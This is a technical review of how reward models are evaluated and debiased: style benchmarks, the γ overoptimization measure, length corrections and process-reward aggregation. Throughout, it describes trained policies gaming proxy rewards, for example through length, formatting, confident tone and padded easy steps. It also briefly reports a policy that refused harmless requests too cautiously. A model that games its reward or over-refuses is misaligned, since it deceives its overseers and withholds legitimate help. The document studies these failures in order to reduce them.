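RM-Bench varies only the length and Markdown formatting of its answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, and they suspect that others may reward particular phrases, such as "think step by step". *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found biases related to length, expressed uncertainty, flattery and the style of particular language models. High hard accuracy on RM-Bench therefore doesn't show that a reweighting has reduced the influence of confident tone. Testing that would require pairs in which the wrong answer sounds certain and the right one is more tentative.

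Other tests use a wider range of changes. reWordBench applies small edits that preserve an answer's meaning, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes large drops in reward models' accuracy under such edits. The changes in *Reward Auditor* (2025) range from adding spaces around punctuation to expanding the text into a longer Markdown version or translating it into another language.

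Developers can also build a version of RM-Bench from their own policy's answers, which are more relevant than answers GPT-4o wrote in 2024. They need one right and one wrong answer per prompt, each in three styles. Once the grader has scored these six answers on every criterion, they can calculate all nine cells of the matrix for any set of weights. The restyled answers need checking, because a summary can leave out the mistake that made the original wrong.

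*Personalized RewardBench* suggests two further checks on such a test set. The first is to train a simple classifier on style features alone. If it can pick out the right answers, style still distinguishes them from the wrong ones. The second is to paraphrase every answer and see whether the reward model's preferences stay the same.

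## Fourteen reward models in mathematics: which cheap test predicts overoptimization

The evidence linking RM-Bench to trained policies comes from only four reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 public reward models in mathematics, where a program can check each final answer. It measured how well each model picks answers under heavy best-of-n selection, then looked for a small, fixed set of answers that would have predicted the result.

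Nine of the 14 reward models give a whole answer one score. The other five are process reward models, which score every step of a solution. Kim and colleagues combined the step scores with a geometric mean because multiplying them would penalize longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten, but the geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases.

The answers came from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy that specializes in mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose policy. Each generated 1,024 answers to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 high-school-level problems.

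### One number for a whole curve

For each reward model, Kim and colleagues fitted the 2022 best-of-n formula to two curves. In the first, f, the gold judgment picks the best of n answers. In the second, g, the proxy picks. Both curves plot the gold score of the chosen answer and never the proxy's own score, so they share a scale whatever units the proxy uses. The degree of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

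γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = k

x is the square root of the KL divergence, and k is its largest value, about 2.44 at n = 1,024. The fitted formula is zero at x = 0, so the curves show gains over a randomly chosen answer. Choosing answers with a proxy can't produce higher gold scores than choosing them with the gold judgment itself, so g should lie below f. γ is therefore the share of the available gain that is lost by using the proxy. When γ is 0, the proxy works as well as the gold judgment, and when γ is 1, it works no better on average than choosing at random.

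For example, suppose the gold curve is x(0.5 − 0.05x), proxy A's is x(0.25 − 0.025x) and proxy B's is x(0.45 − 0.148x). The area under x(α − βx) from 0 to k is αk²/2 − βk³/3, which is 1.24 for the gold curve and 0.62 for each proxy, so both proxies have γ = (1.24 − 0.62)/1.24 = 0.5.

| n | Gold judgment picks | Proxy A picks | Proxy B picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
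| 64 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 1,024 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Proxy A's gold score never falls, while proxy B's peaks near n = 26 and then loses more than a third of its gain. Despite its name, γ measures the whole shortfall, not just the part due to overoptimization, so it can't distinguish proxy B's decline from proxy A's steady gains.

Kim and colleagues calculated γ in two ways. γ_gold uses Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge, the process reward model with the highest accuracy in best-of-64 selection, while γ_oracle checks the final answer. With the MetaMATH policy, the gold model has a γ_oracle of 0.42, so it misses about two-fifths of the gain that a perfect checker would achieve. γ_oracle is therefore the safer measure, but if a reweighting is meant to reward valid reasoning, someone still has to read a sample of the derivations.

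For the Llama policy, the two versions also don't count as separate evidence. For 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold one, the published γ_gold equals 0.567 times γ_oracle to three decimal places, which is too regular for independent measurements. The MetaMATH values don't show this pattern.

### What γ predicted

Kim and colleagues compared γ with three outcomes: best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, best-of-64 accuracy on Gaokao-math (390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, translated into English), and MATH500 accuracy after PPO training. They lacked the compute to run PPO with every reward model, so the PPO results cover ten reward models for the MetaMATH policy and nine for the Llama policy. These are the ten:

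| Reward model | γ_oracle | Best-of-64, MATH500 | Best-of-64, Gaokao-math | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (gold model) | 0.416 | 56.2% | 28.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.457 | 52.8% | 22.3% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.598 | 46.0% | 20.8% | 29.4% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 0.736 | 39.6% | 16.7% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 39.4% | 14.6% | 28.8% |
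| ArmoRM | 0.782 | 37.8% | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.801 | 35.6% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| Llemma-7B-PRM | 0.888 | 32.2% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| Beaver-7B | 0.970 | 29.6% | 11.8% | 26.8% |
| Oasst-RM-Pythia-1.4B | 0.994 | 26.2% | 8.2% | 26.0% |

Across all 14 reward models, the published scores show an r² of 0.99 between γ_oracle and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 (r² is the share of variation explained by a straight-line fit). A high r² is almost guaranteed here, because best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is one point on the curve used to calculate γ. On Gaokao-math, which has different problems, r² is 0.89.

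PPO is a harder test because it changes the policy. Kim and colleagues report an r² above 0.7, and the published scores give 0.75 for the MetaMATH policy and about 0.8 for Llama. However, the MetaMATH policies' accuracies after PPO span only 4.2 percentage points. With 500 problems and accuracy near 28%, each result has a standard error of about 2 points. All the policies answered the same problems, which makes comparisons between them more precise, but many of the differences could still be due to chance.

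The correlation also depends heavily on the two weakest reward models, Beaver and Oasst. Without them, r² drops to 0.59 for MetaMATH and 0.57 for Llama. Kim and colleagues trained for only two passes over 30,000 problems, with a KL penalty, so these runs may have stopped before any serious overoptimization. They are better evidence that γ predicts early gains from training than that it predicts a later collapse.

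Plain best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 predicts the PPO results almost as well as γ does, with an r² of 0.72 for both policies. A developer can therefore get most of the same information from a sixteenth as many answers, without fitting curves.

### Sixteen cheaper tests

Measuring γ takes 512,000 scored answers per reward model (1,024 for each of 500 problems), so Kim and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs fewer. They tried 16 test designs, labeled A to P, which differ in where the right and wrong answers come from, how many there are per problem, and how the test scores the reward model.

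Design A copies the mathematics part of RewardBench. The right answer is a solution written by a person, and the wrong one comes from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Its r² with γ was between 0.01 and 0.03 across both policies and both versions of γ, so it predicted essentially nothing. Three variations on it show what went wrong. These are the r² values with γ_oracle for the MetaMATH policy:

| | Wrong answer from GPT-4 without RLHF | Wrong answer from a randomly chosen model |
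|---|---|---|
| **Right answer written by a person** | 0.03 (A) | 0.25 (D) |
| **Right answer rewritten by GPT-4o** | 0.18 (E) | 0.82 (H) |

Replacing one side of the pair helps only a little, because the right and wrong answers still look different. The human solutions average 219 tokens and often skip steps, while the machine-written ones average 407. Replacing both sides removes most of this difference, so the reward model has to score the answers on their mathematics.

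The weakest reward model in the PPO table, Oasst-RM-Pythia, shows how misleading the cue can be. It scored 95.1% on design A, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 66.4%. When GPT-4o rewrote the right answers step by step, Oasst's score fell to 20.2% and Qwen's hardly changed. In best-of-64 selection, Qwen's choices were correct twice as often as Oasst's.

The same group had already found this problem a year earlier in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduced RewardMATH, which sets one correct solution against nine wrong ones from various models. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, reports accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of that drop comes from comparing more solutions, since guessing gives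 50% on a pair but only 10% when the correct solution must beat nine others.

### Three styles of one mistake

The later designs use several answers per problem. "Varied" below means the answers come from a pool of about a dozen language models, and "styles" means GPT-4o wrote one answer in RM-Bench's three styles. Strict accuracy counts a problem as correct only if every right answer outscores every wrong one. Average accuracy is the share of right-wrong pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Both r² columns are for the MetaMATH policy, and the PPO column is derived from the published scores of the ten reward models above.

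| Design | Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² with γ_oracle | r² with PPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 human | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| H | 1 from GPT-4o | 1 varied | One pair | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| I | 1 from GPT-4o | 3 styles | Strict | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| J | 1 from GPT-4o | 3 varied | Strict | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| K | 3 styles | 3 styles | Average | 0.41 | 0.40 |
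| L | 3 styles | 3 varied | Average | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| M | 1 from GPT-4o | 9 varied | Strict | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| N | 1 from GPT-4o | 9 varied | Average | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| O | 3 varied | 3 varied | Strict | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| P | 3 varied | 3 varied | Average | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Designs I and J differ only in the source of the wrong answers. Design I uses three styles of one wrong answer and has an r² of 0.21, while design J uses three wrong answers from different models and has an r² of 0.92. Across both policies and both versions of γ, r² ranged from 0.07 to 0.41 for the style-based designs I and K, and from 0.84 to 0.94 for design O.

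One of the paper's examples shows why. The problem asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. Since 240 = 2⁴ · 3 · 5, the missing factors are 2² · 3² · 5², so k = 900. GPT-4o's wrong answer includes only one of the two missing factors of 2, giving 450, and its concise, detailed and Markdown versions all contain this mistake. Three other models wrongly answer 120, 225 and 3, each for a different reason. A reward model that misses GPT-4o's error could fail all three style comparisons and still catch the other models' errors.

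Kim and colleagues also measured variety directly by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning. Wrong answers from different models were almost five times as far apart as restyled versions of one answer. The difference was much smaller for right answers, as expected if correct solutions to a problem resemble each other more than incorrect ones do.

Taking the wrong answers from a single other model is risky, because a developer can't know beforehand which model will work. With one right answer from GPT-4o and one wrong answer per problem, r² with γ_oracle for the MetaMATH policy was 0.50 when the wrong answers came from Gemma 2 27B, 0.68 for Qwen1.5 7B, 0.70 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.75 for Mixtral. Drawing wrong answers from many models gave 0.82, and a second random draw gave almost exactly the same value.

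### What this means for style tests

These results don't necessarily count against RM-Bench, because γ and RM-Bench measure different things. Under best-of-n, all the candidates for a prompt come from the same policy, so they probably differ much less in style than RM-Bench's answers do. Even a strong bias towards Markdown has little effect if every candidate uses it. Style bias would do more damage in a long training run, where the policy can move towards whatever style the reward model overrates.

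Design K is also an imperfect copy of RM-Bench. Kim and colleagues created their own style variants for MATH500, and the concise and detailed versions of their wrong answers had similar lengths. In RM-Bench, wrong mathematics answers average 321 tokens in the concise style and 504 in the detailed one. Design K also averages all nine comparisons, which hides the gap between easy and hard accuracy that reveals a style bias.

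They checked whether length differences between styles explained design K's poor result by keeping only the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style. With the MetaMATH policy, r² with γ_oracle fell from 0.41 to 0.34, so the length differences were not the main problem. Replacing K's restyled wrong answers with varied ones, as in design L, raised r² from 0.41 to 0.68, so the wrong answers matter more.

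A developer who reweights a reward model to shift credit from presentation to reasoning needs both kinds of test. The 3×3 style matrix can confirm that presentation now counts for less, and varied wrong answers test whether the larger weight on reasoning helps the model detect mistakes.

### Why the closest match to γ was not the best predictor of PPO

Design O has the highest correlation with γ_oracle, but design P predicts PPO results better, with an r² of 0.83 against 0.74. The two designs use the same answers and differ only in scoring. Suppose a reward model gives three right answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and three wrong answers 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Under strict accuracy, the reward model fails this problem because one wrong answer scores higher than one right answer. Under average accuracy, it gets credit for the eight of nine comparisons it ranks correctly.

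γ comes from best-of-n, which keeps only the top answer and so depends on precise ranking. PPO learns from every answer it samples. In this example, the correct answers average 0.67 and the wrong ones 0.23, so training would mostly push the policy in the right direction despite the one misranked pair. Kim and colleagues give much the same explanation, that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than an exact ranking.

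Kim and colleagues also connect the result to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They advise using γ to check a benchmark rather than as a target when designing one. But nobody had optimized these 16 designs against γ, so the difference between best-of-n and PPO is enough to explain the result.

The gap between O and P is also uncertain. With ten independent reward models, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.26 to 0.93. P leads again with the Llama policy, but only by 0.82 to 0.78, and seven of the nine reward models there are the same.

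Some evidence also supports stricter scoring. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict trained policies better than average performance does. Frick and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they judged reward models by their weaker prompt categories. Stricter scoring across categories can help even if average accuracy works better within a prompt, since a reward model could order most answers well in algebra and badly in geometry. A developer can average accuracy over the answers to each problem and then look at the weakest topic.

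The PPO values in the table also vary surprisingly little. Design H, with just one right and one wrong answer per problem, reaches 0.73, about the same as J and O. Kim and colleagues recommend several comparisons per problem, which clearly help predict γ. But for PPO, most of the improvement comes from making the right and wrong answers look alike and taking the wrong ones from many models.

Strict accuracy also causes a problem for rubrics with yes-or-no criteria, because it counts a tie as a failure. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most language models that graded answers directly scored close to zero on RewardMATH because they often gave right and wrong solutions the same score. When two weightings produce different numbers of ties, a developer should report ties separately or give them half credit. Otherwise, a weighting could look better just because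 its weights are less round and so produce fewer ties.

### Code and safety

To test whether their findings extend beyond mathematics, Kim and colleagues built versions of design P for code and safety. They scored nine reward models on these sets, RewardBench and RM-Bench, then compared the scores with the results of using each model for best-of-16 selection among answers generated by the Llama policy. The code problems came from MBPP+, and the safety test used 200 prompts from WildGuardTest, half of them harmful. GPT-4o-mini classified each selected answer to the safety prompts as refusing or complying.

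In code, the new design correlated more strongly with the results than either existing benchmark did. In safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, but its linear r² was not statistically significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation in safety, so reward models that scored higher on it tended to select worse answers.

The negative correlation is a reason for caution about using RM-Bench's safety score alone, but the evidence is thin. With only nine reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. Kim and colleagues say that relying on a language model's verdicts made the safety results unstable. The experiment also doesn't show why the correlation was negative. It didn't include a PPO run in either domain, so these results support the design only for light best-of-n selection.

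### Weightings are closer together than reward models

All these correlations come from comparing separate reward models that differ in size, training data and even type of output. Two weightings of one rubric share a grader and all of its blind spots, and they are likely to be much closer in quality. A test that separates Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from Oasst-RM-Pythia may not separate two such weightings.

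Four reward models in the middle of the PPO table, GRM-Llama3, Skywork-Reward, ArmoRM and Eurus, have γ_oracle values between 0.736 and 0.801. Eurus has the worst γ_oracle of the four, but its policy scored highest after PPO, at 29.2%. GRM-Llama3 has the best γ_oracle, and its policy scored 28.0%. These differences are within the noise, so neither γ_oracle nor PPO accuracy on 500 problems can rank reward models this similar.

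Kim and colleagues also note that they tested no larger reward models or policies, and no training methods other than PPO. After PPO, their policies solved fewer than a third of the MATH500 problems. Much stronger policies make fewer and subtler mistakes, so a developer would need harder problems and wrong answers from newer models.

Still, design P takes little work to apply to a reweighting. The grader scores six answers to each of 500 problems, 3,000 in total, and the stored scores can be reused for every weighting. Results for two weightings can differ only on the right–wrong pairs whose order changes or that become tied, and there may be few enough of these to read. If the wrong answer contains a false step in most of the newly correct pairs, the extra weight on reasoning is working as intended. If the right answer is simply shorter in most of them, the reweighting may only be rewarding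 shorter answers.

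## Taking answer length out of a learned reward

Length is the easiest surface feature to study because a program can count it exactly. Removing it from a reward is an extreme case of reweighting, with one weight set to zero. If a rubric scores detail separately, the developer only has to change the weight on that score. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no separate weight for length, so the developer must first isolate the part of the reward that comes from length.

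### Two outputs, one of them discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave one reward model two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation of an answer. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, through the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Training also minimizes

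|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score follows it perfectly. A further term keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. Since a quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms, the researchers also fixed the size of each weight vector. Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q alone.

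This reward model was trained on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In 66% of the test pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Held-out agreement | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when the better answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
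| Agreement when the better answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished, while agreement fell by about one point. But the quality head still misranked most pairs in which the better answer was shorter. By the calculation applied earlier to RM-Bench, the bonus for the longer answer is 0.69 for the ordinary reward model and 0.52 for the quality head, a drop of only about a quarter. These are natural pairs, not restyled copies, so some of the remaining bonus may come from content that longer answers tend to include.

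Chen and colleagues then trained policies from Vicuna-7B, a chat model whose answers average 220 tokens. They used PPO and ReMax, a simpler method that compares each answer's reward with the reward for the policy's most predictable answer. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with Vicuna's. Because GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers, they trained policies with many different settings, plotted each policy's score against its average answer length, and compared the best policies at equal length.

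At every average length from 210 tokens up, the best policies trained on the quality head scored higher than the best ones trained on the ordinary reward, even though the ordinary reward had a larger search over settings, including clipping high rewards and subtracting a penalty for each token. Eight college students compared pairs of policies with similar lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred the quality head's policy at all three lengths, by a margin that grew with length. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the quality head's policies scored about 34.6%, against 33.7% to 33.9% for ordinary-reward policies of equal length. Differences on three other benchmarks were below 0.7 points and went both ways.

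Chen and colleagues ran two of the four checks discussed so far, held-out agreement and reinforcement learning with gold judgments, but didn't use a style benchmark or best-of-n. The trained policies are good evidence that the correction helped, but they come from one starting model and one preference dataset.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes two later failed attempts to reproduce the result. Bu and colleagues (2025) used preference data from WebGPT and found that the two-head policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. But they compared the policies at the same training step, when the answers averaged 206 and 261 tokens, so a judge that favors length could explain their result. In the other attempt, the two-head policy ended up worse than the model before training, which may mean the training run itself failed.

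### Many criteria with verbosity subtracted

ArmoRM, the gold judge in Razin and colleagues' experiment, comes closer to the weighted rubrics described at the start. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called the gating layer sets the weights from the prompt alone, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a mathematics problem. A policy therefore can't change the weights by writing its answer differently.

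Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The weights can't be negative, so no choice of weights could cancel this shared bias. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating v from each rating sₖ before combining them:

R = Σ wₖ(x)·(sₖ − cₖv)

Here wₖ(x) is the weight for prompt x. They chose each cₖ so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with v on UltraFeedback. In effect, verbosity gets a negative weight, −Σ wₖ(x)cₖ, which varies by prompt.

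ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Llama 3 reward model it was built from. This was the only one of the four checks run on ArmoRM, and the gain reflects the whole design, not just the verbosity correction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the combined reward can still correlate with verbosity even if no single rating does, because the gating layer mixes the ratings differently for each prompt.

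A bigger problem is that zero correlation describes one set of answers. Suppose a third of the reference answers have a verbosity of 1, a third 2 and a third 3, and that the helpfulness rating rises steeply at first and then levels off:

| Verbosity | Helpfulness rating | After subtracting 2 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

The corrected rating has zero correlation with verbosity over the whole reference set, but it can still depend on length for a policy that uses only some of the verbosity levels. If a policy writes only answers at levels 1 and 2, the longer ones always score higher, so training will lengthen its answers. If it writes only at levels 2 and 3, the longer ones always score lower.

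This curve's shape is realistic. Lamparth and colleagues report that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that an uncorrected reward's relation to length flattens beyond about 100 tokens. The paper's method fits a curve to the relation instead of assuming a straight line, which would fix the table above. The curve would still need refitting if the policy moved to lengths or kinds of answer that the reference set doesn't cover.

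### Where the checks disagreed

Another correction, by Singhal and colleagues in 2023, balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers in the training data. *RRM* (2024) adds training pairs that mix answers from different prompts, so that features unrelated to the prompt stop predicting which answer is better. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts it, without changing the reward model. The results below come mostly from a survey of 30 such studies by Lamparth and colleagues. The win rates for RRM and post-hoc calibration come from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to a set of prompts, and are statistically adjusted for length.

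| Correction | On fixed answers | After selection or training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pairs, Stack data | Agreement down 8.1 points | PPO: preferred to the ordinary policy 57% of the time |
| Balanced pairs, RLCD data | Agreement down 6.9 points | PPO: preferred 44% of the time |
| RRM | RewardBench reasoning down from 94.6% to 90.6% | DPO: win rate up from 33.5% to 52.5% |
| Post-hoc calibration | RewardBench up 2.9 points | DPO: win rate up about 7 to 9.5 points; best-of-64: mixed |
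| Bias fitting | Agreement changed by less than 1 point | Best-of-n, DPO and GRPO: win rate up |

Agreement was a poor predictor of whether a correction would work. Balancing the data lowered agreement by a similar amount on both datasets, but the resulting policy was better than the ordinary one on Stack and worse on RLCD. A developer using RewardBench's reasoning score to judge RRM would have rejected a change that improved the policy.

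The mixed best-of-64 result comes from a new experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used five reward models to pick the best, with and without post-hoc calibration. Across all AlpacaEval answers, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, that average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Calibration removed the tendency for prompts with longer answers to get higher rewards, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

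The calibrated choices won slightly more than half of comparisons with the uncorrected choices for two reward models, slightly less than half for two others, and almost exactly half for the fifth. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by at most 0.6 points with the others. A developer should therefore calculate the length correlation within each prompt and then average the results.

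Even a within-prompt correlation closer to zero doesn't always mean better answers. The same experiment tested the correction from *One Bias After Another*, which finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers and removes it. This brought the correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five reward models. The selected answers improved for four of them, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For the fifth, the correlation shrank from −0.061 to −0.011, but the win rate was only 46.2%. The win rates are also imperfect because they are not fully adjusted for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write at different lengths.

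Style benchmarks are less common in this work. Wang, Donoway and Murfet compared their changes in RM-Bench accuracy with those of *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses features that respond to Markdown in an already trained reward model. Both results come from scoring fixed answers, so the comparison can't show whether either correction would still work when a policy is trained against the reward model.

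### When another feature takes over

Removing one surface feature can increase the influence of another. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confident tone and true quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and normally distributed over the starting policy's answers. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, removing length from the reward changes the ideal policy's average for any other feature by

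−Cov(feature, length)/λ

If the policy's longer answers contain more hedging, the covariance between confidence and length might be −0.5. With λ = 1, removing length then makes the policy more confident by half a standard deviation. If its longer answers also tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5, quality falls by half a standard deviation. A reference set in which the three features are unrelated would not reveal either change.

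Lamparth and colleagues use a model of this kind to prove that results on a fixed reference set can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. They construct four starting policies that give identical results on the reference set, but the correction has a different outcome for each. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also depends on the reference set differing from the starting policy's own answers. If a developer has a large enough pool of the starting policy's answers, they can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by exp(R/λ), as described earlier. This estimate fails if training moves the policy to answers missing from the pool.

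They also tested the idea in training, using GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and did four runs of 600 steps at each setting. They tested factual knowledge with TriviaQA, where the policy writes its own answer and states how confident it is, and MMLU, which is multiple choice.

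| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. These problems did not appear without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the change.

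It's less clear that confidence replaced length as the feature being exploited. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't test whether confident answers earned more reward. Accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% under the strongest penalty. Without a penalty, answers grew by just 12 tokens, partly because of a 256-token limit, so there was little excess length to remove. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm, but it doesn't test whether a penalty can fix a policy that has become verbose.

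Other evidence supports this but doesn't prove it. Miao and colleagues trained a policy using PPO with a length penalty, and its win rate still fell late in training as it began refusing requests too cautiously. They showed the refusals through examples and didn't compare how often they occurred with a run without the penalty. Wu and colleagues used separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, and found that raising the weight on relevance shortened the answers and lowered the other two rewards. This is a direct example of reweighting, but they measured the result with the same rewards they used for training.

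A policy penalized for one feature doesn't always turn to another that is correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a conflict in which they were at fault. Answers endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter, so rewarding brevity might encourage flattery. But in the researchers' GRPO runs, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user challenged it.

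Most studies didn't check whether another feature took the place of length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) ran PPO on two Llama 3 policies with length-corrected rewards and reports that reasoning and knowledge did not suffer, but Lamparth and colleagues found no measurement of other surface features in it or in the work on bias fitting. None of the 30 studies they reviewed had measured the confidence of the trained or selected answers. One exception is *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which tracked refusals of harmless requests under best-of-n. Refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with the corrected reward at every n.

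Several features are easy to track once the answers exist. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. A developer can run the same counts on answers selected under the old and new weights, or written by models trained under them, then have a grader rate the answers for confidence, hedging and flattery.

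### When length is part of quality

Removing length altogether assumes it never makes an answer better. A proof that skips a necessary step is worse for being short, and a question about side effects may need a long list. Bu and colleagues found that balancing the data and using two heads each more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. They kept the length head and learned a weight for it that depends on the prompt. A policy trained on this reward with PPO won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. This was a single run, but it suggests the right weight on length is often above zero.

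*One Bias After Another* sets the goal that length should not change the reward when two answers are equally correct, and should never lift a wrong answer above a right one. This is more suitable than making the reward independent of length, because it still permits a higher reward for an extra step that a proof needs. Mathematics is convenient for testing this goal because a solution can be shortened or padded without changing whether it is correct.

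Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal length, which helps separate better content from a judge's bias toward long answers. The clinical training discussed later uses a similar control. But this comparison can't show which length is best. To find the best length, a developer also needs to compare policies at the lengths they naturally produce, using a gold judgment that checks for correctness and missing content.

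Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying partial corrections when a full one lowers quality. If subtracting half the estimated length effect works better than subtracting none or all of it, the full correction was too large. If every partial correction makes the answers worse, length was probably a proxy for something useful. A developer can run this comparison with best-of-n on stored scores.

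## Rewards for correct reasoning: step scores and claims of correctness

Reducing the reward for length does not by itself favor sound reasoning. Process reward models, which score every step of a solution, and rubrics that require a particular derivation are both meant to reward the reasoning directly. Policies have learned to earn both kinds of reward without doing the reasoning.

### Why adding up step scores pays for easy steps

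Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this summation is the main reason policies exploit process reward models. Any extra step with a positive score raises the total, even if the solution doesn't need it.

They replace the sum with a soft minimum, which multiplies each step score rᵢ by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

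weightᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A lower temperature T puts more of the weight on the lowest-scoring step. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, and the third contains a mistake. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the weights are 0.1%, 0.2%, 99.0% and 0.7%, and the weighted total is 0.205. At T = 1, the third step would have 38% of the weight and the total would be 0.57.

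| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Soft minimum, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.205 |
| With an easy step added | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.206 |
| With the mistake corrected | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.754 |

With the sum, the padding raises the reward by 0.9 and the correction raises it by only 0.6. With the soft minimum, the padding barely raises the reward and the correction raises it by 0.55. A plain average would still reward the padding slightly, rising from 0.65 to 0.70. The soft minimum is a new aggregation and not just a reweighting, because the worst step is in a different place in each solution and no fixed weights could have the same effect.

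Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solution from training that had three steps of planning, then six steps of calculation that contained mistakes. Under the sum, the planning steps earned credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first wrong step earned −1.07. Repeated updates like these teach a policy to plan and never calculate. Under the soft minimum, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

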